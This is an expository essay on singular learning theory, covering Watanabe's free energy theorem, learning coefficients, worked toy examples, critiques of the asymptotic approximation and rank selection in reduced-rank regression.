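# Singular learning theory and whether Bayesian model selection favours structurally correct models

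## The question and the ideas it needs

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian inference in models where many different parameter values give the same predictions. These include neural networks, mixture models and most models with hidden variables. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s using algebraic geometry, because the standard theorems about Bayesian inference fail for such models. Some of the theory's users also conclude from it that Bayesian inference depends on how a model computes its predictions as well as on how accurate they are. That would be surprising, since data enter Bayes' rule only through the probabilities that a model assigns to them.

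Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, study a machine that scans a string of As and Bs from left to right and accepts the string when it reaches an A. A second program could instead count all the letters, count the Bs, and accept if the two numbers differ. If a scanning rule produced the correct answers, both programs match them on every string, but only the first uses the same kind of rule. The question is whether we can use Bayes' rule to distinguish the two programs.

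### Bayes' rule on three programs

A third candidate looks only at the first letter and accepts if it is an A. In this example, one label in ten is wrong at random, so each program gives probability 0.9 to the label it computes and 0.1 to the other. Each candidate starts with a probability of one third, called its prior. We then observe four labelled strings. AB, BA and AA are labelled "accept", and BB is labelled "reject".

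A program's likelihood is the probability it assigns to those four labels. For the scanning and counting programs, it is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The first-letter program gets BA wrong, so its likelihood is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 0.073. The average of the three likelihoods, weighted by the prior, is 0.462. This is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under the whole collection of candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood and divides by the marginal likelihood to give the posterior, the candidate's probability given the data.

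| Program | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for an A | 0.333 | 0.656 | 0.474 |
| Compare two counts | 0.333 | 0.656 | 0.474 |
| Check the first letter | 0.333 | 0.073 | 0.053 |

Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the likelihood. The observed loss L_n of a program is its average negative log-likelihood over the n examples. Using natural logarithms, it is 0.105 for the first two programs and 0.655 for the third. The loss L is the same average taken over the true distribution instead of a sample. If the six strings of one or two letters are equally likely, L is 0.325 for both correct programs. This is the lowest possible loss, and it comes entirely from the random errors in the labels. The first-letter program has a loss of 0.618, which is 0.293 higher. This excess is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth, written K. A K of zero means that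 a program predicts exactly as the truth does.

K controls how fast evidence accumulates. With n examples, the odds against the first-letter program grow roughly as e to the power 0.293n. The odds between the scanning and counting programs stay at whatever the prior set, because their likelihoods agree on every possible dataset. A statistician could favour scanning in the prior, but the data would provide no evidence for or against that choice.

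### From single programs to neighbourhoods

The two programs compute the same function, meaning they give the same output probabilities for each input. They differ in implementation, or how they compute those probabilities. Murfet and Troiani describe this distinction as a central lesson of logic and computer science, and remark that statistical learning theory often treats a model as a function and ignores how the function is computed.

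Whether two programs agree depends on the inputs compared. A lookup table for the six short strings would match the scanning program on all of them but could go wrong on BBA. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives this as the practical reason to care about implementation in neural networks, because two networks with equally low training loss may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training, depending on the algorithm each one implements. The scanning and counting programs, by contrast, agree on every possible string, so they differ only in implementation.

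Singular learning theory breaks the tie by comparing regions of parameter space rather than single points. Real parameters are continuous, so any single point has probability zero. Only a region has positive posterior probability, which depends on all the parameters in it, including those that predict a little worse than the best one.

Suppose each program has its own parameter θ, the probability that it misreads one of its instructions on a given input, with a uniform prior from 0 to 1. In the scanning program this instruction has no effect on the answer, while in the counting program misreading it reverses the answer. The scanning program's likelihood is therefore 0.656 at every θ. The counting program gives a correct label probability 0.9 − 0.8θ, so its average likelihood is the integral of (0.9 − 0.8θ)⁴ from 0 to 1, which is 0.148. The posterior odds are about 4.4 to 1 for scanning, even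 though the two programs predict identically at θ = 0. On average, the odds for scanning grow with more examples, because the data rule out more of the counting program's values of θ and none of the scanning program's.

The choice of dials determined that result, and moving the harmless instruction to the counting program would reverse the odds. To argue that real programs differ in this way, we therefore need a rule for choosing the dials that isn't hand-picked to favour one program. Murfet and Troiani's rule is to allow reading errors at every entry of a program's code, which turns ordinary Turing machines into noisy ones.

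### Singular models

The tie between two equally good implementations can arise only in singular models. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different predictions. It is regular if it is identifiable and its Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the predictions respond to small changes in the parameters, is positive definite, so that every small change has a first-order effect. A model that fails either condition is singular. In a regular model, no two parameters give the same predictions, and with enough data the posterior approaches a bell curve around the single best parameter.

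The simplest singular model multiplies two parameters together:

y = a·b·x + noise

Let the noise be Gaussian with variance 1, let x have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the truth be y = noise, so that x has no influence on y. For a given x the model's prediction is off by abx. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, and averaging over x gives

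K(a, b) = a²b²/2

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross made of the two coordinate axes. Every point on the cross gives the same predictions as the truth, but the points differ in which links in the chain from x to y are cut. The first link is cut where a = 0, the second where b = 0, and both at the centre.

The Fisher information matrix of this model has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 everywhere, so the matrix is never invertible: one can always raise a and lower b in a way that keeps the product fixed to first order. At the centre all four entries vanish. Take the point a = 0, b = 1 and move a by 0.1; K rises to 0.005. Start from the centre and move both parameters by 0.1, and K rises only to 0.00005. The centre is where the cross fails to look like a smooth curve, and geometers call such a point a singularity. (Writers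 on the theory also use the word more broadly. For Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, every zero of K is a singularity of the function K, because K is never negative and so has zero slope wherever it touches zero.)

The posterior concentrates near the centre of the cross, where larger departures from the cross do little harm to the predictions. With a flat prior over a bounded square and the observed loss replaced by its average, the posterior density is proportional to exp(−na²b²/2). If n is large enough for the ridge at b = 0.1 to be narrow compared with the square, integrating this expression over a at that b or any larger b gives approximately √(2π/n)/|b|. The slice at b = 0.1 therefore holds about ten times the probability of the slice at b = 1. Singular learning theory calls such flat or nearly flat directions degeneracy, and the centre has more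 of it than the arms.

Crosses of this kind occur wherever a model has more components than the truth requires. One example is a mixture of two bell curves, one centred at 0 with weight 1 − π and the other at μ with weight π, fitted to data from a single curve at 0. The model is exactly right if π = 0, whatever μ is, and also if μ = 0, whatever π is. A model with hidden states has the same problem when one state goes unused, because that state's parameters can then take any value. In a neural network, a unit whose outgoing weights are zero leaves its incoming weights free. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, have a further freedom at every setting of the weights, because doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information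 matrix of such a network is degenerate at every nontrivial weight vector.

In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet emphasises degeneracy that varies across parameter space, as it does between the arms and the centre of the cross. The doubling-and-halving symmetry isn't what makes the theory interesting, because it exists throughout parameter space, and if it were the only degeneracy, one could divide it out and return to ordinary statistics. Murfet argues that different regions of a network's parameter space have different kinds of degeneracy because they model the truth in qualitatively different ways. If so, comparing degeneracies is an indirect way to compare implementations.

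### Watanabe's programme and its later users

In the abstract of *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999), Watanabe treats the true parameters of a neural network as a geometric object with singular points, and reports a proof of how the marginal likelihood behaves in this case as data accumulate. The proof relies on Sato's b-function, a polynomial that algebraists use to study a function's singularities. Watanabe also gives an algorithm for calculating the numbers in the result. It is based on the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Watanabe's web page *Singular Learning Theory* explains that the theorem allows a change of coordinates after which any singularity looks locally like crossing axes. The function a²b² already has that form, so the cross is a useful guide to more complicated models.

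Watanabe gave the mathematics an interpretation early on. In *Singularities in Learning Theory* (2006), he wrote that a learning machine that estimates the structure of the true distribution, or its hidden variables, has singularities in its parameter space. His examples include neural networks, Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models and probabilistic grammars. This claim is about which models are singular, and one can check it case by case. His 2009 textbook makes a bolder claim. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, a 2023 essay series, quotes its statement that knowledge to be discovered "corresponds to a singularity". This suggests that the knowledge to be learned about the world lies at particular singular points, which reads more like a research programme than a theorem.

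For two decades few people outside Watanabe's group took up the theory. Murfet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it had made little headway in the study of deep learning, and offered their paper as an invitation. Clift and colleagues then applied the theory to programs. They placed the codes of Turing machines inside a continuous space, as the dials above did for the two toy programs, and sampled from the posterior for two small tasks, one of which was detecting an A. *Programs as Singularities* continues that line. Other work measures degeneracy in trained neural networks, where there is an additional gap because the theorems concern Bayesian posteriors, while engineers train networks by gradient descent. *Distilling Singular Learning Theory* describes the core theorems as rigorously proven and their implications for modern deep learning as speculative.

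### Three claims that are easy to run together

The weakest claim is that the posterior can distinguish between implementations that make the same predictions. One clear example is enough to show this, and the cross is one. The example does not show how often this happens in models people use, or how much data it takes.

A stronger claim is that the posterior assigns more probability to the region around the simpler implementation. This claim can be false only if simplicity is defined independently of the posterior, for example as shorter code, fewer hidden units or fewer steps. If "simple" just means "degenerate in the way that increases posterior probability", the claim is true by definition.

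The strongest claim is that the preferred implementation is structurally correct, meaning that its parts and relations correspond to those of the process that generated the data. The toy programs show why this does not follow from the other two claims. If the counting program had produced the labels, the data would have had the same distribution, and the posterior would have favoured scanning by the same odds. Because the data cannot distinguish between two equivalent processes, a fixed preference for one must be wrong when the other generated the data. Defending the claim therefore requires a further premise about the world, for instance that the processes which generate data tend to be the simple ones.

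Murfet and Troiani call their view structural Bayesianism. They hold that Bayesian model selection implies "in many cases" that the posterior can "see" the internal structure of the algorithms in a model, and can consequently prefer some structures to others. They write that the posterior concentrates on programs that "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*". They do not say here that the preferred structure is simpler in any independent sense; elsewhere in the paper they call it "optimal", by the standards of model selection itself. They never define "properly" as matching the process that generated the data, though the word may suggest it, and their argument does not need that meaning. They also concede that no general formal definition of a program's internal structure exists, so they support the link between structure and geometry with worked examples.

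## What the free energy theorem says about which models a posterior prefers

Watanabe's main theorem approximates the free energy F_n of a singular model when the dataset is large. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so a lower free energy means a higher marginal likelihood. We can calculate a free energy for one region of parameter space by integrating the likelihood times the prior density over that region alone. The difference between two regions' free energies is the logarithm of their posterior odds. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a region whose free energy is 3 nats lower than another's is favoured by odds of about 20 to 1.

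With a lot of data, a region's free energy depends mainly on the loss of its best parameter and on how much prior probability lies on parameters that predict almost as well. Singular models differ from regular ones in the second quantity.

### Volume near the best parameters

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters w whose KL divergence K(w) is below a tolerance ε. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks at a rate that depends on the shape of K near its zeros. In the following examples, every parameter has a uniform prior from −1 to 1.

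If K = w², the condition K < ε means that w lies within √ε of zero, so V(ε) = ε^(1/2). If K = w⁴, K is flatter near zero, so w can be as far as ε^(1/4) from zero and V(ε) = ε^(1/4). With two parameters and K = w₁² + w₂², the permitted parameters fill a disc of area πε inside a square of area 4, so V(ε) = πε/4.

The function K = w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes. The divergence of the product model y = a·b·x + noise has the same zeros but is half as large. The permitted parameters satisfy |w₁w₂| < √ε and form a band along both axes that is widest at the centre. Integrating over this band gives the formula in the last row below.

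| K | V(ε) | λ | m | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| w⁴ | ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.316 | 0.100 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πε/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.0079 | 0.00008 |
| w₁²w₂² | √ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

For small ε, all of these follow one law:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) derives the law for any analytic K, meaning one with a convergent power series around each point.

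A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes this in terms of information: when m = 1, halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the number needed to specify the set of permitted parameters. A regular model with d parameters looks like a sum of d squares near its best point, and each square contributes one half, so λ = d/2. Murfet and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as the effective number of parameters. It need not be a whole number, and for w⁴, which has a single parameter, it is one half.

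Curvature affects c but not λ. The valley of 100w² is ten times narrower than that of w² at every small tolerance, but both have λ = 1/2. A broad valley and a degenerate one can have similar volumes at a fixed tolerance, but the degenerate one's volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls.

The coefficient also depends on the truth. If the true relation in the product model is y = x + noise, the best parameters lie on the smooth curve ab = 1, and m is 1. If x has no influence on y, the best parameters form the cross, and m is 2. The model and prior are the same in both cases.

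### Finding the coefficient in harder cases

Murfet and colleagues define λ through the zeta function of the model:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

Here φ is the prior density and z is a complex number. The largest pole of ζ, meaning the largest value of z at which ζ becomes infinite, is −λ. For K = w² the integral is 1/(2z + 1), which has its pole at −1/2. For the cross, the integral splits into two identical factors and gives 1/(2z + 1)². Its pole is also at −1/2 but has order two, and this order is the multiplicity.

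The cross is easy because its K is already a product. We can turn the sum w₁² + w₂² into a product by changing coordinates to w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. Then K = u²(1 + v²), and only u² can vanish. The change of coordinates multiplies areas by a volume factor of |u|, which shrinks them near u = 0. In general, when K contains a coordinate to the power 2k and the volume factor contains it to the power h, that coordinate contributes (h + 1)/(2k). Here h = 1 and k = 1, so the answer is 1, as in the table.

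Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic K, although K may require several overlapping sets. The learning coefficient is the smallest contribution from any coordinate in any set, and the multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates in a single set that attain this minimum. Watanabe notes that neither number depends on the choice of resolution.

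Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, works through a three-parameter neural network with

K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴

In one of the four sets of coordinates, a and b stay the same and a new coordinate t replaces c, with c = ab(bt − 1). Substituting gives K = a²b⁴(1 + t²), with volume factor |a|b². The coordinate a contributes 2/2 = 1, and b contributes 3/4. No other set gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

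The learning coefficient is easier to calculate when K is a sum or product of parts that share no parameters and the prior factorises in the same way. The coefficient of a sum is the sum of the parts' coefficients, and the coefficient of a product is the smallest of them. For most large networks the exact value is unknown, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

### The theorem and its conditions

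If we ignore sampling noise, a parameter w has a likelihood e^(−nK(w)) times that of the best parameter w₀. This factor is close to 1 if K(w) is far below 1/n and close to 0 if it is many times larger than 1/n. The average likelihood is therefore roughly that of w₀ multiplied by V(1/n), the prior probability of the parameters that n examples have not ruled out. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the average likelihood, so volume contributes −log V(1/n), which equals λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus a constant.

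Sampling noise makes the proof harder. Let K_n(w) be the amount by which the observed loss at w exceeds that at w₀. Watanabe writes

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) · A_n(w)

where A_n has an average of zero. At the scale that matters, K ≈ 1/n, the noise is about as large as one nat. On the set of best parameters, however, the definition of A_n reads 0/0. The coordinates from Hironaka's theorem remove this difficulty too: in them A_n is well defined everywhere and approaches a Gaussian random function, so the noise shifts the free energy by an amount that does not grow with n. The theorem is

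F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O_p(1)

where O_p(1) stands for a random quantity that stays bounded in probability as n grows.

The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and the parameter space must be closed and bounded. The prior must be suitably smooth, and the log-likelihood must vary analytically with the parameters. (Rectified linear units have a corner at zero, so networks made of them do not automatically meet the last condition.) Watanabe also assumes that all the best parameters give the same predictions. Finally, let f be the log-likelihood ratio between w₀ and a nearby w on one example. There must be a constant c > 0 such that

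E[f] ≥ c · E[f²]

Since E[f] equals K, this inequality, called relatively finite variance, limits the noise where K is small. It holds whenever the truth is realisable, meaning that some parameter reproduces it exactly. It also holds when the truth is regular for the model, meaning that there is a single best parameter with positive curvature in every direction around it. It can fail when the truth is neither realisable nor regular.

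The prior can cancel the advantage of degenerate points. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, weights each parameter by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, so it is zero at singularities. According to Watanabe, λ is then at least d/2. If the prior is instead positive at the best parameters and the truth is realisable, λ is at most d/2.

In the regular case the theorem reduces to a formula that statisticians have used since 1978, Gideon Schwarz's Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

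BIC = nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n

Here ŵ is the parameter with the lowest observed loss. The BIC penalises a model for its number of parameters, so it applies the same penalty throughout any one model. Deep networks have so many parameters that the BIC would almost always reject them. Murfet and colleagues call this a mathematical error, because the BIC's derivation approximates the posterior with a bell curve, which is invalid for a singular model.

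Singular models can have different penalties in different places. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) by applying the volume law inside a small ball around a local minimum w* of the loss, and measuring the excess loss from w* itself. The free energy of the ball is then

F_n(ball) ≈ nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n

with an error that grows no faster than log log n. The point w* can be worse than the best parameter elsewhere in the model. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, add that w* must be the most degenerate of the equally good points in its ball, since the most degenerate point determines how fast the volume of the whole ball shrinks. They use the name internal model selection for the resulting competition between regions of one model.

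### Two regions that predict identically

Suppose a model has six parameters and two separate regions, each containing a point that reproduces the truth. In the first region, K = w₁² + w₂², and the other four parameters have no effect on the predictions. In the second, K is the sum of all six squares. The learning coefficients are 1 in the first region and 3 in the second. The best points in both regions give any dataset the same probability, so their losses cancel exactly when the free energies are compared. Ignoring constants, the free energies differ by 2 log n, and the posterior odds in favour of the first region are n² to 1.

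If both regions are cubes with sides from −1 to 1 and equal prior density, and we again ignore sampling noise, the odds with constants included are 16n²/π², or about 1.6n². That is about 16,000 to 1 after 100 examples and 1.6 million to 1 after 1,000.

As with the scanning and counting programs, the data change the odds by ruling out more of one solution's neighbours than of the other's. After 1,000 examples, parameters with K far above 0.001 have lost almost all their weight. This confines two coordinates to within about 0.03 of zero in the first region, and six in the second. Ten times as much data narrows each confined coordinate by a further factor of √10. Because the second region has four more confined coordinates, its posterior weight relative to the first region's falls by a factor of (√10)⁴ = 100.

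We can also follow the odds one example at a time. Each region predicts the next example by averaging over its surviving parameters, some of which predict slightly worse than the best. Murfet and colleagues give the resulting increase in average loss as λ/n after n examples, to leading order. The second region's average loss on the next example is therefore about 2/n nats higher than the first's, and these differences add up to 2 log n.

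The product model shows how small such a preference can be. A patch at the centre of the cross and a patch of the same size on an arm both have λ = 1/2 and differ only in multiplicity. The odds of the centre over the arm therefore grow roughly in proportion to log n, so going from a hundred examples to a million roughly triples them.

A slight change to the model gives a stronger preference. If y = a·b²·x + noise and the truth is again that x has no influence, then K = a²b⁴/2. Setting either a or b to zero cuts the connection between x and y and gives perfect predictions. Away from a = b = 0, K rises as a² around the points with a = 0 and as b⁴ around the points with b = 0. The learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, so the odds in favour of cutting the connection at b rather than at a grow as n^(1/4), entirely because the model squares b.

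### A simple region against a more accurate one

Now suppose that the simpler region predicts slightly worse. Its best parameter has a loss 0.01 nats higher than the rival's, and its coefficient is lower by 5. Ignoring constants and noise, its lead in nats is

5 log n − 0.01n

The less accurate region leads by 22 nats at n = 100. Its lead peaks at 26 nats at n = 500, falls to 18 nats by n = 2,000, and vanishes at about n = 4,170, where n/log n reaches 500. At n = 10,000, the more accurate region leads by 54 nats.

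*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that asymptotic formulas of this kind differ from the true free energy by constant-order amounts. A difference of 3 nats favouring the simple region would delay the crossover to about 4,510 examples, and 3 nats favouring the other region would bring it forward to about 3,830.

The simple region's advantage peaks at n = 500, where its extra loss of 0.01 equals the more complex region's extra loss from averaging, 5/500. Beyond that, the complex region predicts the next example better. The posterior still favours the simple region for almost 3,700 more examples, because free energy sums the prediction errors over the whole sequence and the simple region predicted the early examples better. Watanabe notes more generally that the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest loss on new data.

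Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this comparison to the training of AI systems. They worry that training could favour an unintended solution for a time because it is simpler, even if the training data fully specify the intended one. Their argument also assumes, as they acknowledge, that gradient descent follows the posterior's changing preferences.

### Equal loss with different predictions

The n² calculation relied on identical predictions. Two regions can also have the same average loss but predict differently, for instance if one is better on some inputs and the other on the rest. The difference between their losses on each example then averages zero, but its sum over n observed examples fluctuates in proportion to √n.

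If the gain on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the total over 10,000 examples has a standard deviation of 50 nats. If the simple region's coefficient is lower by 2, degeneracy gives it an advantage of 2 log n, or about 18 nats. The more complex region then has the lower free energy in about 36% of datasets. The table shows the same calculation at other sample sizes, ignoring constants and treating the total gain as normally distributed.

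| Examples | Advantage from λ (nats) | Standard deviation of the loss difference (nats) | Datasets favouring the complex region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 5 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 19% |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 50 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 27.6 | 500 | 48% |

Degeneracy matters less here as the amount of data grows. With a million examples, the posterior will usually give almost all its weight to one region, and chance differences in the sample almost entirely determine which one.

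This does not contradict the theorem, because the example violates two of its conditions. The best parameters do not all give the same predictions, and no positive c satisfies E[f] ≥ c·E[f²], because the log-likelihood ratio f between the two best points has mean zero but a positive mean square. The problem can arise between two optimal regions only when every parameter in the model is at least slightly wrong, as one would expect for a neural network trained on text or images. If the truth is realisable, both regions must predict exactly as the truth does.

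Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derive what replaces the theorem when finitely many different predictors tie for the lowest loss. They assume that the usual conditions hold within each region separately. The average free energy becomes

E[F_n] = nL(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂ log n − (m̂ − 1) log log n + O(1)

The new term appears because the posterior can move to whichever region happens to fit the sample better. For two regions, μ is the standard deviation of the gain on one example, divided by √(2π). With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 10,000 examples, the term lowers the average free energy by about 20 nats.

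The coefficient λ̂ also differs from its counterpart in the ordinary theorem, where the smallest coefficient among the best parameters determines the free energy. Here, λ̂ is an average of the regional coefficients, weighted by each region's probability of having the lowest observed loss. With two regions, both probabilities approach one half, so coefficients of 1 and 3 give λ̂ = 2. On this result, the posterior favours the simpler region no more often in the limit than the complex one.

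Nagayasu and Watanabe checked the formula on a curve that rises, stays level and then falls. Their model is a single S-shaped curve, which can only rise or only fall, so it has two mirror-image best fits with equal loss. They simulated at least 10,000 datasets of each size, with sizes ranging from 100 to 600 examples. The average free energy matched the formula up to a roughly constant difference. Both fits have λ = 1, so the simulation supports the √n term but does not test what happens when λ differs between the fits.

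Regions that make nearly the same predictions behave much more like regions whose predictions are identical. If the gain on one example has a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, an advantage of 2 log n exceeds the noise until n reaches about ten million, but if the standard deviation is 0.5 nats, it does so only until n reaches about 680. So whether a difference in λ decides between two solutions in practice depends on how closely their predictions agree.

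The crossover at 4,170 examples also varies between datasets. If the more accurate region reproduces the truth and the noise is Gaussian, an average gap of 0.01 nats per example has a standard deviation of about 0.14 nats from one example to the next. Over 4,170 examples, the standard deviation of the total gap is about 9 nats, enough to move the crossover by roughly a thousand examples in either direction.

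### Finite data and approximate singularities

The theorem holds a model fixed and lets n go to infinity. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob accepts that it is correct in this limit but doubts that real networks come near it. For realistic models, he calls the argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring". One reason for his doubt is that networks have so many parameters that the approximation's errors at a given n can be enormous. In the worst case, guaranteeing its accuracy takes a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. He has co-written work that measures learning coefficients in small networks, so he is not objecting to the measurements.

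His second reason is that the theorem uses the exact shape of the loss at its minimum, and almost any small change to a function with a degenerate minimum removes the degeneracy. Take K = w⁴ + 0.01w². Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the exact coefficient is 1/2. The two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where each is 0.0001. With far fewer than 10,000 examples, the posterior spreads over values of w where the first term dominates, and the free energy grows as if the coefficient were 1/4. The theorem is right for large enough n, but at n = 500 it would give a penalty twice as large as the one that applies.

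Vaintrob gives two examples in which he thinks the singular approximation fails. The first is a network learning modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, treats each neuron's weights as a random draw from one fixed distribution, and he reports that experiments agree with its predictions. The free energy then depends to first order on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, rather than on any basin around a singularity. Its leading coefficient is irrational, so it cannot be a learning coefficient, which is always rational.

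Vaintrob's second example is factorising a matrix into a product of two others. The singular prediction depends on how many of the target matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches space along different directions, are exactly zero. It also requires n to be much larger than the inverse square of the smallest nonzero singular value. In the weight matrices of trained networks, most singular values decline gradually, roughly as i^(−α) with α between 0.3 and 0.5, so there is no clear gap between small and large values. Vaintrob set all the values below a cutoff to zero and compared the singular prediction with the exact Bayesian answer. He reports that the prediction gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong. He considers this example the more damaging one, but it is hard to check because he leaves out much of the mathematics.

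He also replies to his own argument. Worst-case bounds in complex systems are often far too pessimistic, and he expects some interesting systems do satisfy the theory's assumptions. The matrix example may be a poor model of learning in general, or the part of the spectrum that departs from the power law may matter most. He hopes singularities will govern learning in some smaller set of variables derived from the weights.

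Lau and colleagues report accurate estimates of the learning coefficient in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct values are known from theory. A large parameter count therefore does not by itself make the coefficient useless. The result does not address the worry about approximate singularities, because the theoretical values are for exact singularities.

Vaintrob's objection applies to the approximation λ log n, not to the free energy of a region, which is an integral with a definite value at every n. In the example K = w⁴ + 0.01w², the posterior at n = 500 gives this valley more weight than the exact coefficient would suggest. We can still compare regions by the volume of parameters that the data have not ruled out. If Vaintrob is right, though, we can no longer calculate that volume from the algebra of an exact singularity.

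### Loss first, then degeneracy

For large n, the posterior favours regions with lower average loss, because a difference in average loss contributes an amount proportional to n, which eventually outweighs all the other terms. Between regions with identical predictions, it favours the one with the smaller λ or, if the coefficients are equal, the larger multiplicity. If the multiplicities are equal too, the preference depends on the constants, which include the curvature of the valleys and the prior density.

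The process that generated the data affects this ranking only through the data's distribution. That distribution determines L and K, and K and the prior together determine λ and m. In experiments with a simple family of networks, Murfet and colleagues found that λ increases as the true distribution becomes more complex relative to the model. Complexity here means how hard it is to express the distribution with that model's parameters. No term in the formula compares the parts of w₀ with the parts of the process that produced the data.

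## Statistical models in which the true structure is known

A statistician who simulates data knows which process generated them and can check whether the model with the lowest free energy has the same structure. In most of these tests, the structure is the rank of a matrix or the number of subpopulations in a mixture.

### The rank of a matrix

Reduced-rank regression predicts several outputs from several inputs through a narrow middle layer:

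y = BAx + noise

The matrix A turns the inputs into H hidden quantities and B turns those into outputs, so the product BA has rank at most H. The true matrix has rank r, the number of independent patterns linking inputs to outputs. If H is larger than r, the model has hidden quantities it doesn't need. The divergence K is proportional to the squared distance between BA and the true matrix (*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, 2007), and many pairs of A and B have the same product.

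Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe found the learning coefficients of this model in 2005. For an N×N matrix they depend only on N and on the sum s = H + r:

λ = s(4N − s)/8 if s is even

λ = (s(4N − s) + 1)/8 if s is odd

The multiplicity is 1 for even s and 2 for odd s. (Rectangular matrices need extra cases when one side is much longer than the other.) The formula reproduces Watanabe's values for 6×6 matrices of true rank 3. For 4×4 matrices it gives the following coefficients.

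| Model rank H | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | Half the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (m = 2) | 3.5 | cannot fit | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5 (m = 2) | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 (m = 2) | 6 | 7 (m = 2) | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 (m = 2) | 7.5 | 16 |

We can work out some of these entries by hand. A rank-1 model has four incoming weights a and four outgoing weights b. If the true matrix is zero, K is proportional to |a|²|b|². Each factor is a sum of four squares, which has learning coefficient 2. The product takes the smaller of the two coefficients, which is also 2, and its multiplicity m is 2 because the two are equal.

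A rank-2 model can reproduce the zero matrix by setting to zero the incoming weights of one hidden quantity and the outgoing weights of the other, which imposes eight conditions. The model can also do this with combinations of the two hidden quantities, and the choice of combination restores one degree of freedom. This leaves seven conditions, and half of seven is 3.5.

If the true rank is 2, we can insert any invertible 2×2 matrix and its inverse between B and A without changing the product. Four of the sixteen parameters are therefore redundant, so λ is 12/2 = 6 instead of 8.

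In each column, the smallest model that can reproduce the truth has the smallest coefficient. When the true matrix is zero, the rank-1 model beats the rank-2 model by 1.5 log n + log log n, or about 12 nats after 1,000 examples. A rank-0 model, which has no parameters, beats both. Models whose rank is too low lose by an amount proportional to n. So with enough data, the marginal likelihood recovers the true rank.

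### Estimating the free energy from data

The table has an awkward feature for anyone analysing real data, because one must know the true rank to look up λ. Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) avoids this by estimating the free energy from posterior samples. It weakens the data by raising the likelihood to the power β = 1/log n, and then averages the total loss:

WBIC = average of nL_n(w) over the weakened posterior

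The weakened posterior extends to parameters whose K is around 1/(nβ). Under the volume law, the average of nK over this region is about λ/β, which equals λ log n because β = 1/log n. WBIC therefore has the same two leading terms as the free energy, and it can be computed without knowing λ.

Watanabe tested WBIC on 100 simulated datasets of 500 examples each, using a 6×6 matrix of true rank 3. It chose rank 3 every time. The rank-2 model scored about 3,000 nats worse than rank 3, while ranks 4, 5 and 6 scored only 6.8, 12.2 and 16.6 nats worse on average. Differences in λ log n alone would give gaps of 9.3, 15.5 and 21.8 nats for these larger models. The observed gaps are about a quarter smaller, and Watanabe attributes similar errors in his estimates of λ to the terms that grow more slowly than log n.

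In *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) use the theoretical coefficients directly. These coefficients depend on the true model, which is unknown, so their criterion, sBIC, averages over the possible truths. For example, the score of a rank-5 model is a weighted average of its approximate marginal likelihoods for true ranks 0 to 5, with each weight proportional to the score of the model of that rank. The smallest model's score doesn't depend on any other score, and each larger model's score can then be found in turn by solving a quadratic equation.

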